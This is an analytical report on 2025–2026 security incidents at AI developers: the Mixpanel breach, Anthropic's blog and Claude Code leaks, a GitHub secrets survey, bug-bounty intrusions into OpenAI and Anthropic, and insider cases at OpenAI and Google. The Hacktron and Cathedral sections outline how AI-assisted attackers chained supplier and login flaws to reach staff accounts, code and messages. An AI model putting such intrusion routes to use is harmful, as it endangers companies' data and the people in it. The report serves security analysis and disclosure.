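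According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on November 9. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI published its statement the next day and said that it was notifying the affected organizations and users. Customers therefore heard at least 17 days after Mixpanel learned of the attacker.

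The date of Mixpanel's first warning to OpenAI is missing. If the warning came on November 24, OpenAI acted very fast, but if it came on November 10, OpenAI knew for two weeks that an intruder had been inside a supplier that held its customers' names and e-mail addresses. OpenAI could not have told individual customers which of their data had been taken before it saw the dataset, which is a fair reason to hold back personal notices. It could still have sent a general warning to everyone who used the API site. The main danger was phishing (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender), which a thief can begin on the day of the theft.

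The stolen records included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but OpenAI said they did not include chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. Accordingly, the company warned customers about convincing fake messages and recommended multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), but said they did not need to change passwords or keys.

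OpenAI also dropped Mixpanel and promised broader security reviews of its other suppliers, though outsiders cannot check those reviews. OpenAI did not explain why an analytics supplier held names and e-mail addresses at all. It could probably have studied how people used the site with account numbers alone, and then the thief would have had no addresses to write to.

OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces the opening of OpenAI's original statement, which included the sentence "Users of ChatGPT and other products were not impacted." OpenAI corrected the statement on December 19, 23 days later. It removed that assurance and added that the breach had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, namely those who had sent requests to the help center or had logged in to the API site.

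OpenAI called this change a clarification. It explained that the original post had named "API users" as the people affected, but did not mention that the post had also ruled out ChatGPT users. OpenAI added that it had identified and notified everyone affected in its first round of messages. If so, it had information contradicting its public statement more than three weeks before it changed the text.

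### Anthropic's drafts and source code

Anthropic had two exposures within a week in March 2026, and outsiders discovered both. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the files for Fortune and supplied the count. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure that day, and the company closed public access to the files.

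Many of the files were discarded banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives, and one image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The most valuable was a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos. Fortune (2026) quoted its description of a new tier of models, "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers, so the leak forced it to discuss a product earlier than planned.

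Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", referring to the content management system, the software used to publish its web pages. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the files were early drafts and involved no customer data, AI systems or core infrastructure. Anthropic uses Claude to write much of its software, but the spokesperson said that none of the company's own AI tools had caused the mistake.

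"Human error" is an accurate but incomplete explanation, because Anthropic chose the tool and its settings. Professionals who examined the data told Nolan that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. People who upload files all day will sometimes forget to do that, and each time they forget, a document is exposed. If the system denied access by default, as the NSA advises, a forgotten click would keep the file private, and at worst a web page would be missing a picture.

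Five days later the researcher Chaofan Shou found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in a public package. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a registry from which programmers download software. Companies usually compress such code, which makes it hard to read, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that translates the compressed code back into the original. It exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

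Shou posted his discovery on X, where millions of people saw it, and within hours others had copied the code to GitHub, as reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but programmers had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Readers of the code also found signs of unannounced features.

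Anthropic told CNBC that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is right if a breach means a break-in, but the code still became as public as if someone had stolen and published it. Anthropic also said that the package contained no sensitive customer data or credentials, which outsiders could check because thousands of programmers had the files. Its assurance about the 3,000 blog files is harder to check, because few people outside Anthropic are known to have seen them.

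The packaging mistake had happened before. According to a summary accompanying NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, Anthropic fixed an earlier exposure of the tool's code in 2025, but the problem returned in version 2.1.88. The repetition is more damaging to Anthropic than either leak alone. An automatic check that refuses to publish any package containing a source map is easy to write and doesn't depend on people being alert. After the second leak, Anthropic said it was "rolling out measures" to prevent another but didn't name them.

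### How common such leaks are

News coverage gives a poor idea of how often AI companies expose secrets, because someone has to look for an exposure and publish it before it can be reported. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a survey from November 2025, offers a rough base rate for one kind of exposure. Researchers searched GitHub for passwords, API keys and similar secrets belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms that includes Anthropic, but left out the few without a GitHub presence. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

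The researchers found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, or roughly 30. A token that one unnamed company had left in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys belonging to that company's employees also exposed the training data of many private models. A company's size on GitHub was a poor guide to whether it had leaks. One with no public repositories and only 14 members had a leak, while another with 60 public repositories and 28 members had none that the researchers could find.

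The researchers searched old versions of files, deleted copies and employees' personal repositories, so 65% is the share of companies with at least one secret anywhere in that material. It is not a yearly rate and does not measure how many secrets outsiders used. It also leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google. As in the DeepSeek case, Wiz had a commercial interest, because it sells security products and the report recommends that companies scan for secrets. Still, the search found nothing at about a third of the companies, so it evidently could produce a clean result.

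Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or received no reply. Wiz did not publish the number of warnings, and a company that never replies may still cancel a leaked key. Even so, the result suggests that many AI companies lack a working contact for security reports. xAI, by contrast, answered GitGuardian's report of its leaked key.

By this standard DeepSeek responded fairly well, because it acted on Wiz's warning. The comparison is loose, since a leaked key and an open database are different problems, and the survey does not measure how often companies leave users' conversations open to the internet.

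### What a quick fix leaves open

Many warnings lead to no action, so a company that closes an exposure within hours has at least shown that a warning reached someone with the authority to act. But closing the exposure only stops new access. Copies already taken remain, as happened with the 40,000 copies of Claude Code's source.

A fast repair may fix only the fault that was found. Closing two ports at DeepSeek would not show whether another server had the same fault, or why nobody at the company had noticed the first. In 2023 OpenAI went beyond repairing its bug and added a second check that any data from the temporary store belonged to the user who had requested it. Because that check would catch a different bug with the same effect, it is better evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident than the speed of the repair is.

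Companies often add that they have found no evidence of misuse, which means little without logs. For an open database, the log has to record every connection and what each visitor requested, going back to the day the exposure began. An intruder with full control of the database may be able to delete these records, so the log is reliable only if the company stores it somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

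Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's publishing system was built to serve files to the public, so a stranger's request for a secret draft would have looked much like a reader's request for a picture. Investigators would have to pick out requests for files that no published page linked to, which is possible only if the system recorded the name of each file it sent. Nolan also noted that AI coding tools now make it much easier to search through public files, so companies should expect more such visitors.

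OpenAI was unusually frank about these limits in its account of the ChatGPT bug. It wrote that the leak of payment details might have begun before March 20, though it had confirmed no earlier instance. Its listed repairs included better logging to detect the fault and "fully confirm it has stopped". OpenAI could evidently use its older logs to identify the people affected during the nine-hour window, but not to rule out every earlier case.

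Access logs also can't show what a thief does with the data afterwards. A phishing message to someone whose data was stolen from Mixpanel doesn't pass through Mixpanel's or OpenAI's systems, and the victim may never learn where the sender got the address. A company can report who opened a file and when, if it kept the records. Telling users which dates its logs cover and how many visits it can't explain would help them more than assuring them that it has seen no misuse.

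## Security researchers inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the company's internal code. In October, another startup, Cathedral Systems, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems and staff messages. Both teams were working under bug bounty programs, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws under set rules.

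These intrusions are a useful test of how much had changed since someone broke into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. That intruder has never spoken publicly, so nobody can check OpenAI's account of what he took. Hacktron and Cathedral can describe how far they got, so a developer that plays down the damage risks being contradicted publicly. They are not neutral witnesses, though, because both sell security services and a dramatic break-in helps them attract customers.

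### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

Hacktron's researchers started at OpenAI's community forum, a public site separate from the staff forum in the 2023 case. A flaw in the forum's software, made by another company, Discourse, let them onto its server. A mistake in OpenAI's own login system then let them take over employees' accounts. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, a commentary by Trent (2026), dates their first look at the forum to July 23. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* dates the breach to July 25.

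Press accounts differ on how many employees lost control of their accounts. Rai, citing a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, mentions one account, while Reuters reports several. Both may be right. According to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, the researchers compromised several ChatGPT accounts, and one employee's setup in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, led them to the monorepo.

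They opened a harmless pull request there (a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect) and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. They wrote that what they could theoretically have accessed was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", because people can connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex.

The pull request shows that Hacktron could propose changes to OpenAI's code, but not that anyone would have approved them. Plumb stresses the difference between what an account can read and what it can change. Code review protects against sabotage but not against theft, which requires only read access. OpenAI says it keeps model weights out of the monorepo, and Hacktron's findings don't contradict this because the researchers never looked for weights there.

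Even so, the route they took reflects poorly on a company that should assume breach. A public forum is one of the systems an attacker is most likely to compromise, and a break-in there should have exposed little else at OpenAI. In 2023 an intruder read the Slack channels open to all staff. Three years later, one employee's account still gave access to most of the company's code and possibly Slack.

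Hacktron's researchers used a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with looser restrictions for authorized security work. Tom's Hardware reports that their attempts with the earlier Opus 4.8 had failed. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) ("OpenAI's systems were hacked with the help of Anthropic's AI models") puts the cost of using the model at under $3,000. It also quotes Hacktron's view that complicated code no longer protects ordinary companies, because a model can now do the hard work of turning a bug into a reliable attack.

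Trent disagrees with that emphasis, arguing that people chose the target and found the weak points, that a fix for the flaw in the forum's software already existed, and that the login mistake was OpenAI's. He concedes that the software's maintainers had not treated the fix as a security patch, which gives OpenAI and Discourse some excuse for missing it. His argument about the login system is stronger, because although Claude made the forum easy to break into, OpenAI had decided how much else a break-in there could expose.

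### Anthropic's business software

The Washington Post reported the Cathedral intrusion on October 26, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's own report. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, which summarizes the Post's story, Cathedral's researchers spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's software before they turned to business tools that other companies supply to Anthropic. The 12 hours in the headline is the time Cathedral's AI agents needed and does not include those earlier days.

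The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It told Reuters that the data included business contact information for customers and partners, as well as basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

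If that is right, Anthropic protected its most valuable files, the model weights, much better than its staff's conversations. Days of direct attempts on Anthropic's own software apparently failed. But staff discussions of unreleased or advanced models can contain the research secrets that RAND's researchers worry about, and OpenAI lost material of this kind in 2023. Even if nobody took code or weights, the Slack messages might have been useful to a rival.

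A developer who publicly resigned in September 2026 said Anthropic was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine in *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* ("They broke through the defenses in 12 hours"). Cathedral's agents reached such messages within weeks.

Outside specialists mostly blamed Anthropic's dealings with its suppliers. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called the discovery serious, according to Inc. Russia. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems remains an acute problem across the industry, but that the report showed a gap in how Anthropic handled suppliers and the company could have done better. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic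 in 12 hours*, was more forgiving, saying that a company is only as secure as the weakest supplier it connects to, however good its own engineers are.

Krell's remark is true of a company that gives every supplier's tool access to everything. But a company can limit what each tool may read, so that a flaw in sales software exposes sales records and not the messages of people who train models. The sources don't name the tools or explain how the agents moved between them, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic had limited each tool's access.

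### Who noticed the intruders

"Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," Anthropic told the Post, adding that it had cut off Cathedral's access the same day. No source reports that OpenAI noticed Hacktron before the researchers reported themselves.

Its statement is less precise than it sounds. "Some" implies that the monitoring missed other activity. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If an alert sat unread until the report arrived, the monitoring helped very little. Even if the statement meant the day of the alert, the agents reached salary data and Slack before anyone stopped them, and a hostile intruder could have copied the same material in that time. When AI agents can find a way in within hours, a company has to react to an alert within minutes to protect much of its data.

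OpenAI also had less time to notice the intrusion. The whole operation took under 72 hours, and the researchers say they reported the flaws immediately after gaining access. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report. That is quick, but OpenAI was working from the intruders' own detailed report, so its speed shows little about how it would have handled an intruder who didn't report the flaws.

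A company that assumes breach would next check whether anyone else had used the same route earlier. Anthropic says it found no sign that anyone had. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also shut down the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. The company lost some working time, but assume-breach thinking recommends this step. However, much of the evidence about earlier intruders would be in the suppliers' logs, and Anthropic has not published how far back those go.

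Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, quoted by TechRadar, credited Anthropic for its monitoring and response, but argued that "the real measure of remediation is independent verification" that the routes are closed. The same measure applies to OpenAI. According to Rai, the company conducted an internal security review after Hacktron's report. OpenAI told Reuters that it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In its quoted replies, it does not mention searching for earlier intruders.

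Anthropic also briefed federal officials, which OpenAI did not do in 2023. This is an improvement, though Anthropic may not have had much choice. A senior Trump administration official told the Post that Cathedral's report had circulated within the government, so officials could have learned of the intrusion without Anthropic. The coverage gives no date for the briefing.

### Small rewards at OpenAI

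OpenAI says on its security page that it values input from "hackers acting in good faith". It paid Hacktron $6,500. According to InfoCity, the payment covered only the flaw in the login system because the forum software was formally outside the bounty program.

Companies have some reason to exclude software they don't write from bug bounties, since they can't repair it themselves and don't want to pay for every bug in a supplier's product. But the login flaw was OpenAI's own, and it turned a break-in at a public forum into control of staff accounts. OpenAI had offered up to $100,000 for exceptional findings since March 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025), and Hacktron received 6.5% of that maximum.

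One member of the team had earned far more elsewhere. Hacktron's *Harsh Jaiswal*, a profile of the company's chief research officer, lists bounties of $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for flaws that let him run code on their servers. Those were different flaws, and the figures come from his own company, but they suggest what a researcher of his skill can expect to earn. If the model cost close to the $3,000 that InfoCity reports, the three researchers had about $3,500 left to share from the OpenAI work, or less than $1,200 each.

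OpenAI publicly thanked the researchers for getting in touch and sharing their findings. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had earlier reacted less graciously, with a message that included the words "pretty sad", for which he later apologized. The apology counts in his favor, but OpenAI would have been better off if its most senior security executive had not needed to make one, because other researchers will judge from such exchanges whether it is worth reporting what they find.

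A report to OpenAI from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that makes free security tools for Mac computers, stalled in September until its author contacted people he knew at the company. OpenAI then paid $500 for it. The delay is more worrying than the sum, because a researcher without friends at OpenAI might have given up, leaving the flaw open for whoever found it next. Many of Wiz's warnings to AI companies about leaked secrets had also gone unanswered.

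Researchers at Parameter Labs received another modest payment, $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* ("OpenAI raises its rewards for finding vulnerabilities"). The article describes OpenAI's earlier rewards as rather low compared with competitors'. These are a few cases out of many, and people who feel fairly treated seldom make the news. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek.

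Hacktron tested OpenAI's systems despite the low rewards, and gained publicity and later a partnership with OpenAI. Researchers who want neither have less reason to spend days on OpenAI's systems, and less scrupulous ones can look for a buyer who pays more.

### Anthropic's quarrel with Cathedral

Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken the bounty program's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems, and that Cathedral's report exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral stated in the report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted industry practice.

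Cathedral's statement does not answer the complaint about disclosure. A researcher who opens very few files can still leave some out of the report, and a company needs the full list to work out what an intruder saw. AI agents make that list longer because they can try many routes at once, but a careful operator can record every step they take. Cathedral could probably settle the matter by giving Anthropic those records. Anthropic could also name the activity it says Cathedral left out. Until one of them does so, outsiders have no good way to decide who is right.

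Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, but it can't give permission on behalf of its software suppliers. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral told those suppliers about the flaws, and that nobody has published their names, for security reasons. Both steps protect the suppliers' other customers, who may have been vulnerable to the same attack.

Cathedral's report called the weakness of ordinary business software "a wake-up call for every company in America", and the anonymous administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". A foreign intelligence service has more people, money and patience than a startup, so it could plausibly gain similar access. That doesn't mean it could take the weights, since by Anthropic's account Cathedral never got near them. Anthropic is right that the case does not show the worst outcome,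 but the Slack messages are not trivial.

The official has a stake in the matter. RBC-Ukraine notes that the Pentagon had already restricted the use of Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons. According to Inc. Russia, three federal agencies had also recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral, and the administration was working with the firm on simulated AI attacks.

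Cathedral had a strong commercial interest in making the danger look large. It sells offensive and defensive hacking services to the US military and government, and a faster break-in at a better-known target makes those services easier to sell. Former employees of the cost-cutting body DOGE founded the company a few months before the intrusion. Its founders include Marko Elez, who had leaked a key to xAI's models in 2025. Inc. Russia, citing the data company PitchBook, reports that investors had put in $160 million and valued the company at $1.4 billion.

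Even so, Anthropic confirmed the intrusion, and Stamos, who works for another company, found it serious. Cathedral's interest is a reason to rely on its evidence about what the agents reached but to be more careful with its view of what a foreign power could do.

### How the public found out

The public learned about both intrusions from someone other than the developer. Hacktron described its work on X on September 18, 55 days after it reached OpenAI's code, and OpenAI then replied to reporters. Cathedral notified Anthropic in early October, and about three weeks later the Post published its story, which included Anthropic's statement.

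Both intervals are much shorter than the fifteen months between OpenAI telling its staff about the 2023 intrusion and the Times reporting it. The developers had little to do with the difference, because Hacktron and Cathedral, unlike spies, wanted people to know what they had done. The dates therefore can't show whether either company would now announce an intrusion that nobody else would reveal.

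Some delay was justified in both cases because OpenAI had to wait for Discourse to repair its software and Anthropic had to wait for its suppliers. Once the repairs were complete, each company could have published its own account before the finder or a newspaper did. Stating the dates, the systems involved and the limits of its knowledge would have given readers less reason to wonder what it was leaving out.

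The timing made the news more awkward for Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public only hours earlier, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* ("Anthropic was hacked by an AI startup in under 12 hours"). No source shows that anyone planned the timing. The customers and partners whose contact details Cathedral reached had a more direct interest in the breach than investors did, and the coverage does not establish whether Anthropic notified them before the Post's story appeared.

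### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, the first and largest of its reported changes. The move came within weeks of Hacktron's report and of the attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, but Reuters did not tie it to either event. OpenAI has not published what the engineers built. Their work could matter more than the other changes, because limiting what an employee's account can open requires engineers to rebuild access rules one system at a time.

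On November 2, after Reuters asked for comment on employees' security concerns, OpenAI announced the security sprint with Cathedral, a period of concentrated testing alongside OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI was hiring the firm that had embarrassed its main competitor a week earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a partnership with Hacktron on November 6.

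The work with Hacktron addresses the right weakness. In Hacktron's announcement, *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang writes that the researchers will prioritize connections with outside services. Hacktron had entered through such a connection in July, and Cathedral had used outside software against Anthropic. Inviting the people who broke in to try again is also sensible.

The arrangement has a drawback for outsiders. Hacktron told the public about the July break-in on its own initiative, but paid partners usually work under confidentiality agreements, so the next flaw that Hacktron or Cathedral finds may reach only OpenAI. Their praise of OpenAI has already become less informative. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said in OpenAI's announcement that OpenAI was "setting an important example". Four days later, Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was "setting a strong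 example".

OpenAI also raised its bounties under publicly available terms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for an exceptional flaw is unchanged from 2025 at $100,000. Three bonuses can raise it to $172,000, multiplying it by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature, 1.15 for a good report, and what works out to another 1.15 for the researcher's record with the program.

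Few researchers will receive the top reward, so the increase in the middle of the scale matters more. Four times Hacktron's $6,500 would be $26,000, close to the new limit for an ordinary critical flaw. The increase does not help researchers whose reports stall, as Objective-See's did.

OpenAI promised to pay the difference to anyone whose award in the previous 30 days would have been larger under the new ranges. Hacktron did not qualify because OpenAI had paid it by September, before that period began.

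## Employees accused of spying at OpenAI and Google

Employees already have logins and badges, whereas Hacktron and Cathedral had to find flaws to get inside OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. In October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of secretly recording conversations at the company's offices. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not yet proved any of their allegations.

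### The recorder behind the television

On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a memory card and a detachable camera sensor, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

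Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team. Prosecutors say he had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there, but cameras recorded him nearby on several dates.

Investigators also examined a chatbot account that was linked to Alfozan's wife and shared identifiers with his own account. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports that between September 24 and 30, someone used the account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, listen to it live and encrypt its memory card. Some prompts referred to the MAC address (a number that identifies one piece of network hardware) of the recorder OpenAI found. If that is right, the prompts tie the account to that recorder, but they do not show who typed them.

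On October 5, cameras showed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office. The bag also held his wallet and ID, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

### Whom OpenAI told, and what it left out

OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on October 9. No source gives the date of the referral, but OpenAI must have made it within about nine days of finding the recorder. The company fired him on the day of his arrest. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI said it had coordinated the dismissal with investigators to avoid interfering with the case.

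Firing the suspect at once would have warned him to destroy evidence. The October 5 footage and the recorder in the bag both date from the period when he was under suspicion but still at work. The risk of leaving him there depended on how much his login could still access, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the case on October 13, the day the court unsealed the complaint, when it would have become public anyway. There is no public record of what OpenAI told its staff before then. It had good reason not to tell most of them while the suspect was still coming to the office.

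In a public statement quoted in Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement left out the material most at risk from a hidden microphone, which would record conversations rather than copy files or data. According to the complaint, executives often used this room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

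In November prosecutors described a larger loss, telling the court that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings. They said he had recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, at least one of them between OpenAI and a foreign government. These claims appear in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* ("A Saudi engineer at OpenAI secretly recorded the company's meetings"), a Romanian summary of a Financial Times story. Prosecutors also said he had uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox and made AI-generated transcripts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

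A device installed on September 28 and found on September 30 could have captured at most about 48 hours of sound. If there were three weeks of recordings, someone had been listening well before OpenAI noticed, and the company's statement that the employee had planted the device "a few days earlier" would describe only its last placement. According to Antena 3, the recorder was found in a routine check, which is to OpenAI's credit, but the company would also have either missed a recorder in earlier checks or made no checks during those weeks.

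### The evidence of a Saudi connection

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The charge does not allege that he spied for anyone, although on the day of the announcement Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats".

Prosecutors brought a foreign connection into the case during the dispute over bail. In an October 18 filing, they said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026, the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested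 OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026).

Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for, according to prosecutors. His lawyer responded that he had a US citizenship interview on November 6, The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

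Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody on October 19, even though the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his bail, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A grand jury indicted him on the interception charge on October 27, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* ("Saudi former engineer accused of bugging OpenAI indicted by grand jury").

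Prosecutors then conceded that they knew of no evidence that he was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, on November 24, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, which cited The New York Times.

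At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the concession, because engineers handle their employer's secrets every day, and having them on a computer isn't the same as stealing them. The defense says most or all of the government's concerns will prove "illusory", and had earlier portrayed Alfozan as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

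The public evidence supports the allegation that he made the recordings much more strongly than the suggestion that he made them for Saudi Arabia. The Financial Times reported that he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular figure in circles connecting Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia. Someone in that position would probably know Saudi officials even if he passed them nothing. Evidence that he sent the recordings to someone would be far more informative than his contacts, but prosecutors have not reported any.

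### Eleven months of copying at Google

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. They later added three more theft counts and seven counts of economic espionage, which is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

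He copied the documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In December 2023, two weeks before he quit, he downloaded them to his own computer.

Reports differ on how much he took. Information Age says more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. The Wire China, which attended the trial, reports that prosecutors alleged he took more than 1,200 documents, totaling over 14,000 pages and containing 105 trade secrets. The Justice Department referred only to "thousands of pages" when it announced the verdict.

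Google evidently did not stop the copying while it was happening, since Ding still worked there eight months after it ended. Copying the files to Google Cloud may have helped him avoid notice. A Google engineer's transfer to Google Cloud stands out less than a transfer to another company's storage service, unless the monitoring software distinguishes company accounts from personal ones. What finally alerted Google is less clear, because prosecutors' summaries focus on what Ding did.

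Ding also risked exposure by pitching a start-up on stage in Beijing in November 2023, at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" for the technology he allegedly stole. A search of his file transfers at the time of the pitch could have uncovered the copying before he downloaded the documents.

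Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). No source reports a sentence for Ding. Google thanked the jury for "sending a clear message". The jury found that Ding stole the secrets and meant to benefit China, but it was not judging Google's security.

### Why valid access is hard to police

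Identity checks don't stop an employee from spying, because the employee is who they claim to be. The company has to limit each employee's access to what their job requires and monitor how they use it.

Narrow permissions would not have stopped Ding from taking documents he needed for his own work. To catch that, Google had to notice that he was sending them to a personal account. File permissions don't protect against a microphone, so the equivalent restriction at OpenAI is a locked door. Alfozan allegedly entered the executive room on October 5 without authorization. Perhaps the door was open to all staff, someone let him in, or security staff were already watching and chose not to stop him. If the door was open to all staff, OpenAI prohibited his entry but did not physically prevent it, much as xAI had a rule against the edits employees made to Grok's prompt but did not block them.

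Monitoring employees produces many false alarms because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are stealing secrets, and its software flags 80% of thieves and 1% of honest staff in a year. It will flag four thieves and about 50 innocent people, so roughly 93% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. An alert can justify a discreet look at someone's records, but it is far from enough to justify an accusation.

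### Searching everything an employee may read

An assistant that answers questions from a company's internal records makes it harder to rely on permissions. An employee asks a question in ordinary language, and the software searches the calendars, documents and messages it can access and summarizes what it finds. If it follows the employee's permissions exactly, it reveals only what the employee could have found by hand. But few people would have the time to look, and before such tools existed, that helped protect the records, though by accident.

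Prosecutors say Alfozan used an AI tool available to OpenAI employees to find documentation about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to the Reuters story on NDTV. Antena 3 identifies the tool as Codex. He allegedly asked it about a visit by Saudi communications ministry officials to OpenAI's offices on September 9, and later asked for any "internal context" on the meeting, such as Slack messages. According to the complaint, he also asked about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where senior leaders worked.

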